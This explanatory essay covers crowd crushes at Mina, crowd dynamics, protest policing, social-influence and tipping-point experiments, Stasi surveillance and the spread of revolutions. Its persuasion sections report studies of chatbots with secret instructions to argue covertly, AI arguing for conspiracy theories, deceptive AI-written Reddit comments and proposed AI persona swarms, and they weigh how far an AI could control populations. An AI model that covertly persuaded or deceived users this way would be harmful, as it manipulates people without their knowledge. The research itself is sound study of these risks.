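On 12 January 2006, at least 346 people died in a crush at Mina, near Mecca, during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage. Pilgrims there throw pebbles at three pillars, which the Jamarat Bridge lets them reach from more than one level. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen (2007) report in *Crowd turbulence* that several hundred thousand people were waiting to begin the ritual that day. The same team's other study, *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, analysed video from a camera above the bridge's 44-metre-wide entrance. Software extracted more than 30 million measurements of people's positions and speeds within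 an area of 20 by 14 metres.

The recording shows the crowd losing control of its movement in stages:

1. Until about 11:53, pilgrims walked forward smoothly.
2. The flow then fell below 0.8 people per second for each metre of width, and people began to stop and start. Waves of stopping travelled backwards through the crowd for more than 20 minutes.
3. At 12:19, the crowd began to throw people in all directions. They stood so close together that they moved whether they wanted to or not.
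4. About 10 minutes later, people fell. Those behind could not stop, so they trampled the fallen or tripped over them, and the area of fallen people grew.

The place was flat and fairly open, and few people were walking against the flow. The danger came from a feedback loop. Where density exceeded six people per square metre, the flow dropped to a third or less of its previous level. More people were then arriving than leaving, so the density rose further. People in the most crowded spots also pushed for more room, which made the movements more violent. Helbing and colleagues judged such movements practically impossible to control, even with large numbers of security staff.

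Crowds in Pamplona, Spain, become almost as dense every year without such disasters, so they are much easier to study. More than 5,000 people gather in a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide for the opening of the San Fermín festival. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowds from nearby buildings in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (*Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, 2025). They counted heads to measure density and compared successive video frames to measure movement.

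In the last hour before the opening, the average density climbed to nearly six people per square metre, and reached nine in places. At about four (±0.5) people per square metre, the motion changed sharply, and groups of hundreds began to move together in rough circles, returning to almost the same place every 18 seconds. No music or signal set this rhythm, which was much slower than any normal movement of the body. About as many groups circled clockwise as anticlockwise.

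The rhythm depended on how much space the crowd had. After the opening, security staff divided the crowd in two, and each half circled faster than the whole had. In the researchers' equations, the crowd's motion and the force people use to propel themselves keep turning in the same direction, so the crowd never settles. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) notes that the physical cause of this turning is still unclear. A later model, in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026), produces similar circles from the way people's legs and bodies move as they lose and regain their balance, though each circle takes about 12 seconds.

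Gu and colleagues found the same circling in video from the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in a crush at the entrance. They therefore argue that the movements of dense crowds are periodic rather than turbulent. That conclusion may not extend to Mina, where pilgrims were pressing towards a bridge and the earlier analysis found irregular movements. Direct comparisons are scarce because researchers find it hard to collect data from dense crowds, a difficulty noted in the review *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025).

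The engineer John Fruin had earlier described a similar change, writing that at about seven people per square metre a crowd becomes almost fluid, and shock waves can carry people three metres or more. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) recommended keeping large crowds below three to four people per square metre.

| People per square metre | What happens | Where researchers saw it |
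|---|---|---|
| 4, on average | Large groups start to circle | Pamplona |
| More than 6, locally | Flow falls by two-thirds or more | Mina |
| About 7 | Shock waves can carry people several metres | Various events, according to Fruin |
| About 8 | Large groups circle shortly before a fatal crush | Duisburg |
| 10 or more, locally | People are still moving, often involuntarily | Mina |

Local density can differ greatly from the average. At Mina, the densest spots typically held about twice the average, so a crowd with a seemingly safe average of three people per square metre could already contain spots with six. The density at which a crowd becomes dangerous also varies with people's body size.

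The Pamplona crowd is far more predictable than a pinball among three disks, but this doesn't make it controllable once it is moving, since a circling group can weigh more than 10 tonnes. Physics Today suggests that Pamplona has escaped disaster partly because people can spread into the square's side streets, while the entrance at Duisburg had few ways out. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, give other likely reasons, such as the event's short length and the participants' awareness of the risks. The forecast is mainly useful as a warning. Cameras can detect the circling while people are still moving by less than a body's width, which might give organisers time to stop more people from entering.

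### Redesigning the Jamarat Bridge

After the 2006 disaster, the Saudi authorities focused on preventing dangerous crowd densities. Crowding at the pillars was partly a problem of timing. If three million pilgrims came evenly over 24 hours, 125,000 would arrive each hour. But on the last day of the ritual, about two-thirds of the pilgrims came within seven hours, or about 286,000 an hour for a total of three million.

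Helbing and colleagues, who advised the authorities and included a Saudi official, list the main changes for the next Hajj, held in December 2006 and January 2007.

| Area | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Builders gave the pillars a long, elliptical shape | More people could throw pebbles at once |
| Layout | Planners left no room for crowds to collect on the plaza | People kept moving |
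| Direction | Streets and the plaza became one-way | Pilgrims leaving did not meet those arriving |
| Scheduling | Registered groups received times and routes | Arrivals were more even |
| Monitoring | Cameras counted pilgrims automatically | Staff could see which routes were filling up |
| Balancing | Security staff could divide people between the ground floor and two ramps | No single entrance became overloaded |
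| Obstacles | Officials removed people camping in the streets | The routes kept their full width |

Most of these changes didn't require persuading the pilgrims of anything. A one-way street steers everyone who enters it, as a chute steers cattle. Only the scheduling depended much on obedience, and Johansson and colleagues recommended enforcing it with checkpoints and fines. They also advised filling routes to no more than 70% of capacity, because flows vary and the cameras miscount.

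Monitoring works best when staff can use it to decide where to go. An alarm based on average density could ring for hours during the Hajj, and security staff cannot be everywhere. The researchers instead calculated a "pressure", the density multiplied by the variance of people's velocities. In 2006 this passed a critical level about 10 minutes before people began to fall. The stop-and-go waves had started about 25 minutes before that, and staff could have spotted them by playing the video at high speed. But the critical level depends on the method of measurement, so staff at other sites would have to work out their own.

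The next Hajj was safe even though more pilgrims came, but 2005 had also passed without a disaster at the bridge, so one safe year proves little. The longer record is better evidence, because at least six of the 13 pilgrimages from 1994 to January 2006 had a fatal crush near the pillars and none of the following nine did. During those later years the authorities also replaced the old bridge with a much larger one, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

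On 24 September 2015, a far deadlier crush happened elsewhere in Mina when two streams of pilgrims heading for the bridge met at the junction of Streets 204 and 223. The Saudi government counted 769 deaths. The Associated Press added up the figures from pilgrims' home countries and found more than 2,400. The health minister blamed pilgrims who had not followed the schedule, while some survivors blamed road closures. The government never published the results of its inquiry, so the cause remains disputed.

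One-way routes and schedules are meant to prevent two streams of people from meeting as these did, whatever the cause. Helbing and colleagues had warned in 2007 that a larger bridge would require changes to avoid bottlenecks elsewhere. The managers had solved the problem at the spot they knew to be dangerous, but their control could still fail at a weaker junction on the way there. It failed even though the crowd wanted to cooperate and the managers had years of practice, cameras and almost unlimited authority over the site.

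### Police and unwilling crowds

Police at a protest or a football match often have to stop people from going where they want. For much of the 20th century, many officers shared the view of the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their judgement and easily turn violent. An officer who believes this has reason to treat everyone in the crowd as a threat.

The social psychologist Stephen Reicher used participants' accounts and other records to reconstruct a conflict between police and students in London in November 1988. The students were marching against a plan to replace grants with loans, and police stopped them from crossing Westminster Bridge to reach Parliament. At first, most of the students wanted to protest peacefully and a few wanted a confrontation. The police blocked all of them, then used force against peaceful and hostile students alike.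 Many peaceful students came to see the police as unfair and felt they had more in common with the militants than before. They became more willing to push back, and their numbers made them feel able to. To the police, this seemed to prove that the whole crowd had been dangerous from the start.

Clifford Stott, Reicher and others found a similar pattern in the London poll tax riot of 1990 and among England football fans in Italy that summer. These crowds drew together against the police, whereas a frightened flock moves away from the dog.

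Based on this work, Reicher, Stott and their colleagues recommended that police learn what a crowd wants, help it pursue its lawful aims, communicate throughout the event, and act only against people who are causing harm. The best-known test was the 2004 European football championship in Portugal. In the cities that hosted matches, the police kept riot units out of sight while officers in ordinary uniforms talked to fans and dealt with trouble early. They arrested only one England fan for a violent offence in those cities. In the resort of Albufeira, where a different force had not adopted this approach, riots broke out on two nights.

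The comparison is useful because both places had England fans during the same tournament. But nobody assigned the policing methods at random, and young people drinking late in a resort may differ from fans who have travelled for a match. British courts had banned more than 2,000 known troublemakers from travelling, which probably made the whole tournament calmer. Researchers who evaluated the policing had also helped design it.

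Sweden set up dialogue police units after riots at a European summit in Gothenburg in 2001, and English police forces introduced liaison teams after criticism of their tactics at the G20 protests in London in 2009. These officers talk to organisers before a march and stay with the crowd during it. Case studies describe disputes that the officers settled without force, sometimes by telling commanders that a crowd was less hostile than it looked. However, commanders may choose dialogue for events they already expect to be peaceful, which would make the method look more effective than it is. Some protesters also refuse to speak to liaison officers, suspecting them of gathering intelligence. When dialogue succeeds, the police usually let the protest go ahead in exchange for the protesters accepting a route or a finishing time.

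A barrier in Mina and a police line at Westminster Bridge have much the same physical effect, but people respond to each according to what they think it is for. Pilgrims go around the barrier because they expect the detour to get them safely to the pillars, so the layout and a few people who know the way can steer very large numbers of them. Protesters try to work out what the police intend and change their plans in response, so a tactic that worked at one march may fail at the next.

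## Changing what groups of people choose and believe

Advertisers and political campaigners want to change what people choose or believe, not just redirect their movement as barriers and one-way streets do. Researchers have tested how well such influence works by showing people what others chose, planting a stubborn minority in a group and, more recently, having AI systems argue with people one at a time.

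### Hit songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that ran the same online music market many times to see whether the same songs would become hits each time. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

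Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads measured how appealing each song was on its own. The other visitors could also see how many people had already downloaded each song. The researchers divided these visitors at random among eight "worlds", so that each world had the same songs and similar listeners. Each world kept its own download counts, which started at zero.

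The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to overlook.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the market without counts, and ranking the songs increased the inequality. Salganik and his co-authors also measured how unpredictable a song's success was, by comparing its market share in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. For example, if a song took 1% of downloads in one world, 2% in a second and 6% in a third, the differences would be 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, and the average 3.3. By this measure, success was less predictable when visitors could see the counts, and even less predictable when the songs were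 ranked.

The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A song that gained a small lead by chance attracted more listeners, much as a few cockroaches under a shelter attracted others. Salganik and colleagues concluded that more skill or information would not have made the hits fully predictable, because the same songs and similar listeners produced different hits each time. However, a controller who could alter the download counts might not need to predict the hits.

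### False rankings

Salganik and Watts tested this kind of manipulation in a follow-up with 12,207 participants, published in 2008. They let a normal ranking develop and then reversed it, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. The site showed new visitors the false download counts and added their own downloads to those counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, and the manipulation could promote a mediocre song. But the very best songs gradually regained their popularity, so the reversed ranking did not last for the market as a whole. The manipulation also made the market less useful to visitors, who downloaded fewer songs overall.

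The recovery may have happened because people still judged the songs for themselves. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the original data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that other people's choices affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it.

People can also correct for a false signal. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a website to receive a fake positive vote, a fake negative vote or no fake vote as soon as they appeared. A fake positive vote made later positive votes more likely. A fake negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough extra positive votes to cancel them out.

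*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a correction could spread. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, their choices give others a reason to choose it too. A manipulator would therefore do best where people can't easily judge quality for themselves or don't care much about it.

### How a minority can change a convention

With some conventions, people mainly want to do what everyone else does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to replace such a convention. They recruited 194 people online and split them into 10 groups of 20 to 30.

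In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it. Centola and colleagues paid each person 10 cents if the names matched and deducted 10 cents if they didn't. People could see what their partner had typed but not what the rest of the group was doing. Even so, each group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then had planted members, called confederates, start typing a different name every time. The other members could not tell who the confederates were. In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

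At first, people lose money by switching to the new name. If a quarter of the group types it, someone who sticks with the old name matches 75% of the time and earns an average of 5 cents a round, while someone who switches loses an average of 5 cents. But people have limited memories and can meet several confederates in a row by chance. In the researchers' model, each person types whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters.

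The chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners typed the new name is about 1 in 70 when confederates make up 25% of the group, but only about 1 in 1,500 when they make up 15%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch. If there are too few confederates, people who switch keep meeting others who use the old name and soon switch back.

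The model puts the tipping point at about 24%, but this depends heavily on its assumptions.

| Assumption in the simulations | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| People remember their last 12 encounters | About 24% |
| People remember only their last 4 encounters | A little over 10% |
| People remember their last 100 encounters | About 40% |
| People remember 12 encounters and value a match on the new name twice as much | Less than 10% |
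| People remember 12 encounters and each person meets only 10 others | Slightly over 20% |

The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas people may be strongly attached to a language or a religious custom, so the experiment doesn't show that 25% of a population can change every convention. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* notes that a lack of experimental data has made it hard to predict when a society will reach a tipping point.

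A controller who tips a convention could still get a lasting result from a temporary effort. Once everyone types the new name, nobody gains by going back to the old one alone, so the confederates could probably leave without undoing the change. But they would have changed only one choice, and they could do so only because people wanted to match one another.

### Conventions among language models

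In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported similar results for groups of AI language models. Baronchelli had also worked on the human experiment. They paired copies of a model and gave them points for choosing the same name. Each copy received a record of its own recent encounters but no information about the whole group. The copies developed shared conventions, which a committed minority could then overturn.

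The required size of the minority varied widely with the model and with the name the group already used, since groups of models tended to favour some names over others. These biases could appear even when a single copy showed no preference before interacting with others. The human participants were different people playing for money, whereas the groups of models consisted of near-identical copies following the same instructions. So although the experiment shows that this kind of takeover doesn't require human psychology, it gives no reason to expect the same tipping point in people, or in a group that mixes people and AI systems.

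### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

A controller can also try to change each person's mind directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the four experiments that Clark cited as evidence of AI's advantage in persuasion. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

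The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 for most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
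|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much information they could provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims could also persuade people, who mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate.

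In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system increased the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm increased it by 7p. Donations are better evidence of influence over behaviour than changes in ratings, but giving away up to £1 is a very small sacrifice.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, most of the effect had faded. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

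*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in American trials, a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Hackenburg's experiments moved opinions on policies much more, perhaps because people have firmer views about well-known candidates, though the two studies differed in other ways.

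Making people doubt their views may also be easier than making them more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI system to weaken or strengthen people's political views in conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations could increase it.

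### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, participants had agreed to have a conversation that the researchers had arranged. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to wait for a suitable topic to come up or risk annoying its user. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test how much this matters. They paid American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight:

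- The first group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about 10 times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The covert arguments would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert arguments ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so their real effect on the vote could be zero.

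The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of its users. This happened even though the researchers chose a topic connected to jobs and money, and after five weeks added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings.

Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did encounter the arguments, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered many openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats offered few, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

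The comparison probably favours the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. Most people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks before the final survey, if at all. Among those who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the rest of the group.

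The covert arguments also made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could argue more often or more forcefully, but that this would make the attempt easier to detect. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model specifically to persuade.

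### What a 21-point shift leaves unchanged

A shift of 21 points would decide most referendums, but it is far from tight control. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people would support a proposal without any persuasion, and that an open conversation with each of them raises this to 610. If nobody moves the other way, the calculation is:

- 400 people support the proposal, as they would have anyway.
- 210 people change sides.
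- 390 people still don't support it.

The conversations changed the votes of 21% of the people. That is enough for a controller who needs a majority, but not for one who needs nearly everyone to comply.

Controlling people's lives would also require influencing many of their decisions. If each person had an independent 61% chance of agreeing to each of 10 requests, only about 0.7% (0.61¹⁰) would agree to all of them. Some people are easier to persuade than others, so the real share would probably be higher. But even if the same 61% agreed every time, the other 39% would still refuse.

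The shift may not last either. If it faded as much as the AI systems' effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. A controller could hold the conversations just before a vote, but would have to keep repeating them to influence daily behaviour.

Shifting a group's average, tipping a convention and dictating one person's actions therefore require different amounts of power. Persuasion can change a group's overall result even when most members don't change. Tipping a convention can change what almost everyone does, but only where people benefit from matching one another. Dictating what a particular person does requires overcoming their reasons for refusing, which no agent in these experiments came close to doing reliably.

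### Competing persuaders

In most of these experiments, nobody argued for the other side. In public life, people can also hear the other side from friends, the news or another chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The conversations could substantially increase or decrease belief, but later corrections reversed the increase.

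The truth had an advantage in some comparisons but not all. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more very large changes in belief, and they greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. Arguments for the theories had little effect on those posts. When told to use only accurate information, the AI system became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, but a controller willing to lie would not give it that instruction.

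If two equally persuasive systems reach the same people, their effects might largely cancel out, but access could be unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the best systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for, so a company might have an advantage even if every campaign could use its product. A controller could also prevent rivals from reaching people at all, as governments have tried to do through censorship.

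People's limited attention constrains even a persuader with no competition. Holding one 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters would take about 11.7 million hours of the voters' time. More computing power would let an AI system hold all the conversations at once, but it would not make people want to have them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026.

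This may help explain why strong experimental results have not led to obvious effects in politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive in practice, there should be signs of it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no such signs. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, since a 1-point change in an election would be hard to trace to a chatbot.

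Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI systems have the same advantage outside experiments, but defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, directing people's attention and inventing new ideologies. A test based on one conversation would miss these. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A system that could only persuade would depend on people finding its reasons convincing.

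### Many AI personas

An AI system could also pretend to be many different people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of AI personas could join online communities and make an unpopular opinion look widely shared. This would combine persuasion with the social influence seen in music markets and conventions. Sellers and performers have long used people in a similar way. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* cites audience members hired to applaud and fake bidders who drive up auction prices.

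Researchers from the University of Zurich tried a simpler version on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Over several months, they secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments from accounts with invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. Their draft results suggested that these comments changed people's minds several times as often as typical human comments did. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and users objected to the deception. The users may also have been unusually open to persuasion, since they had come to have their views challenged. The accounts did not work together to imitate a consensus.

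Centola's confederates did work together, so they show what a coordinated group might achieve on a small scale. But in a community with 100,000 real members, a controller would have to add more than 33,000 accounts to make up a quarter of the total. AI could make those accounts cheap to run, though the controller would still have to get them past identity checks and keep them from looking too similar. Fewer accounts might be enough if they posted much more often than real members, because people respond to what they encounter.

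The longest of these experiments gave people 12 weeks with a chatbot, so they cannot show how people would respond to such a campaign over several years. People might rely on AI personas as friends and trust their advice, which would give a controller more influence than a stranger has in 14 minutes. They might also become more suspicious of everyone they meet online, as rats become wary of new food after a poisoning campaign. Nor did anyone in the experiments have to risk a job, a friendship or their safety by doing what a chatbot suggested.

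## How governments have controlled populations

Rulers are no more intelligent than the people they rule, so their record cannot show what greater intelligence would add. But they have other advantages that can substitute for it. A secret police force can pool reports from thousands of agents, knows far more about most citizens than they know about it, and can imprison people who disobey. Governments have used these powers on whole countries for decades, far longer than any of the persuasion experiments lasted.

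### One in 75

East Germany was a communist state from 1949 to 1990, and its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts the Stasi's strength in the 1980s at about 85,000 regular staff and 142,000 unofficial informers, or about one person in 75 altogether. Counts of informers vary, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's figure of 189,000 for 1989, in a country of 16 million.

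The Stasi's informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Stasi officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. They rarely had to force anyone, because some recruits believed in the cause and others wanted help with their careers. The authorities used the reports to keep suspects out of university or deny them promotion, and often made trouble for their relatives too. The Stasi also spread distorted stories about people, with enough truth to be believable. Most East Germans knew that informers were everywhere, so they discussed politics only in very small groups.

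After Soviet tanks put down an uprising in June 1953, East Germany had no mass protest for 36 years. The Stasi's control of people inside the country was only part of the reason, because the government also stopped most people from leaving. Between 1949 and 1961, about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left. The government then built the Berlin Wall and ordered its border guards to shoot. From 1962 to 1988, only about 0.1% of the population left each year, nearly all of them with permission, and roughly 1,100 a year got out illegally.

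Even so, the state controlled private life only loosely. Most East Germans could receive West German television and watched it in the evenings, and by the 1970s the government had largely given up trying to stop them.

### What the informers cost

Lichter and colleagues tested whether the spying did lasting damage by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. East Germany was highly centralised, so two such counties could be similar in most respects. But each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some relied on informers much more than others, so the two counties could have very different numbers of spies. Simply comparing heavily watched counties with lightly watched ones would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state.

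The researchers counted only informers who actively spied. These informers made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, and their share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. The researchers compared East Germans by where they had lived in 1989, using a household survey that followed them for up to 20 years after reunification. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more spying, which is about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people.

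| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Lower by 0.1 standard deviations |
| Tendency to repay unkindness in kind | Higher by 0.18 standard deviations |
| Monthly income | Lower by €84 |
| Share of time spent unemployed | Higher by 1.4 percentage points |

People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to become self-employed. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the idea that distrust caused some of the economic harm. The estimates depend on neighbouring counties being otherwise alike, though the effects were larger where both sides of a border had belonged to the same province before the war. The estimates also leave out any harm that surveillance did equally everywhere, so the total harm was probably greater.

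### How one person can start a revolution

In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. Ten months later, in the country's first free election, the renamed ruling party won 16.4%. Officials had falsified some of the 1989 result, but most people did vote for the list, often without using the voting booth. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means hiding one's real opinion in public because of social or political pressure.

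Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published a model of how such pressure can suddenly give way, seven months before the Wall fell. Each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Both sides reward their supporters, with company and approval as well as jobs, and a bigger side gives bigger rewards. People also dislike pretending. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so each person weighs only these personal gains and losses, and joins the opposition when

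*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) ≥ *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *S* is the share of people expected to support the opposition, and *x* is how much a person privately wants change, on a scale from 0 to 1. *F* and *f* are the rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets. The condition is then *S* ≥ 1 − *x*, so someone with an *x* of 0.8 joins the opposition once its expected share of support reaches a fifth.

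Consider a village of ten people.

| Person | Private wish for change (*x*) | Protests once this many others do |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 |
| D | 0.7 | 3 |
| E | 0.6 | 4 |
| F | 0.5 | 5 |
| G | 0.4 | 6 |
| H | 0.3 | 7 |
| I | 0.2 | 8 |
| J | 0.0 | 10 |

A protests alone. B and C are each waiting for two others, so nothing more happens. Now suppose the police beat up B's brother, and B's wish for change rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the village's average from 0.53 to 0.54. B now needs only one companion and joins A. Two protesters are enough for C to join, three are enough for D, and so on until nine people are protesting and only J has stayed at home.

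A police chief who counted protesters the day before would have found one malcontent among ten people and no sign of trouble. B's threshold could also have fallen without B changing their mind, for example if B had heard that the police had orders not to shoot.

Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even people who are well placed to foresee them. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. As late as December 1978 Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. However, the model cannot predict when a revolution will come, and it is difficult to test, because a quiet country may have many hidden opponents or hardly any.

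The village example also makes protest look more dependent on one person than it usually is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, studied an older version with 100 people, in which changing a single threshold cuts the number of protesters from 100 to one. They added some randomness, so that people might join slightly earlier or later than their thresholds dictate. In one setting, a person who is waiting for 2% of the group has a 45% chance of joining at each step when only 1% are protesting. Small gaps between thresholds therefore tend to close by themselves, and the outcome depended much less on any one person's threshold. The same randomness could start a protest in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and its effects grew with the size of the group. A ruler of millions therefore could not rely on preventing a protest by finding and arresting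 one key person.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

On 31 August 1989 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his district chiefs whether another uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One officer assured him that it wasn't, because they were there to prevent it. Four days later about a thousand people demonstrated in Leipzig after prayers at St Nicholas Church. The protests continued on later Mondays and, by rough estimates, the crowds grew.

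| Monday | Demonstrators in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | About 1,000 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 300,000 |

The Wall opened on 9 November. The steady growth of the marches fits Kuran's model, in which each march makes the next one safer and more attractive. But people also had new reasons to think that protest was less dangerous. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, so thousands of East Germans were already escaping, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that his troops would not rescue the government as they had in 1953. The decisive night was 9 October, when thousands of armed police and militia stood ready in Leipzig. Local commanders, who had no clear orders from Berlin, decided not to attack so large a crowd.

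The Stasi had reported widespread discontent, even among party members, so lack of information was not the main problem. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, said after he lost power that he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could read the same things in the Western press.

The Chinese government had faced protests at least as large in Beijing that June. It sent in soldiers, who killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, and the protests ended. People who have hidden their opposition can form a huge crowd within weeks, but a government may survive if its soldiers are willing to fire on the crowd.

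### What Chinese censors delete

In Kuran's model, people decide whether to protest by guessing how many others will. A government that wanted to prevent a cascade of protests would therefore try to hide signs of people acting together, and might worry less about complaints. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found roughly this pattern.

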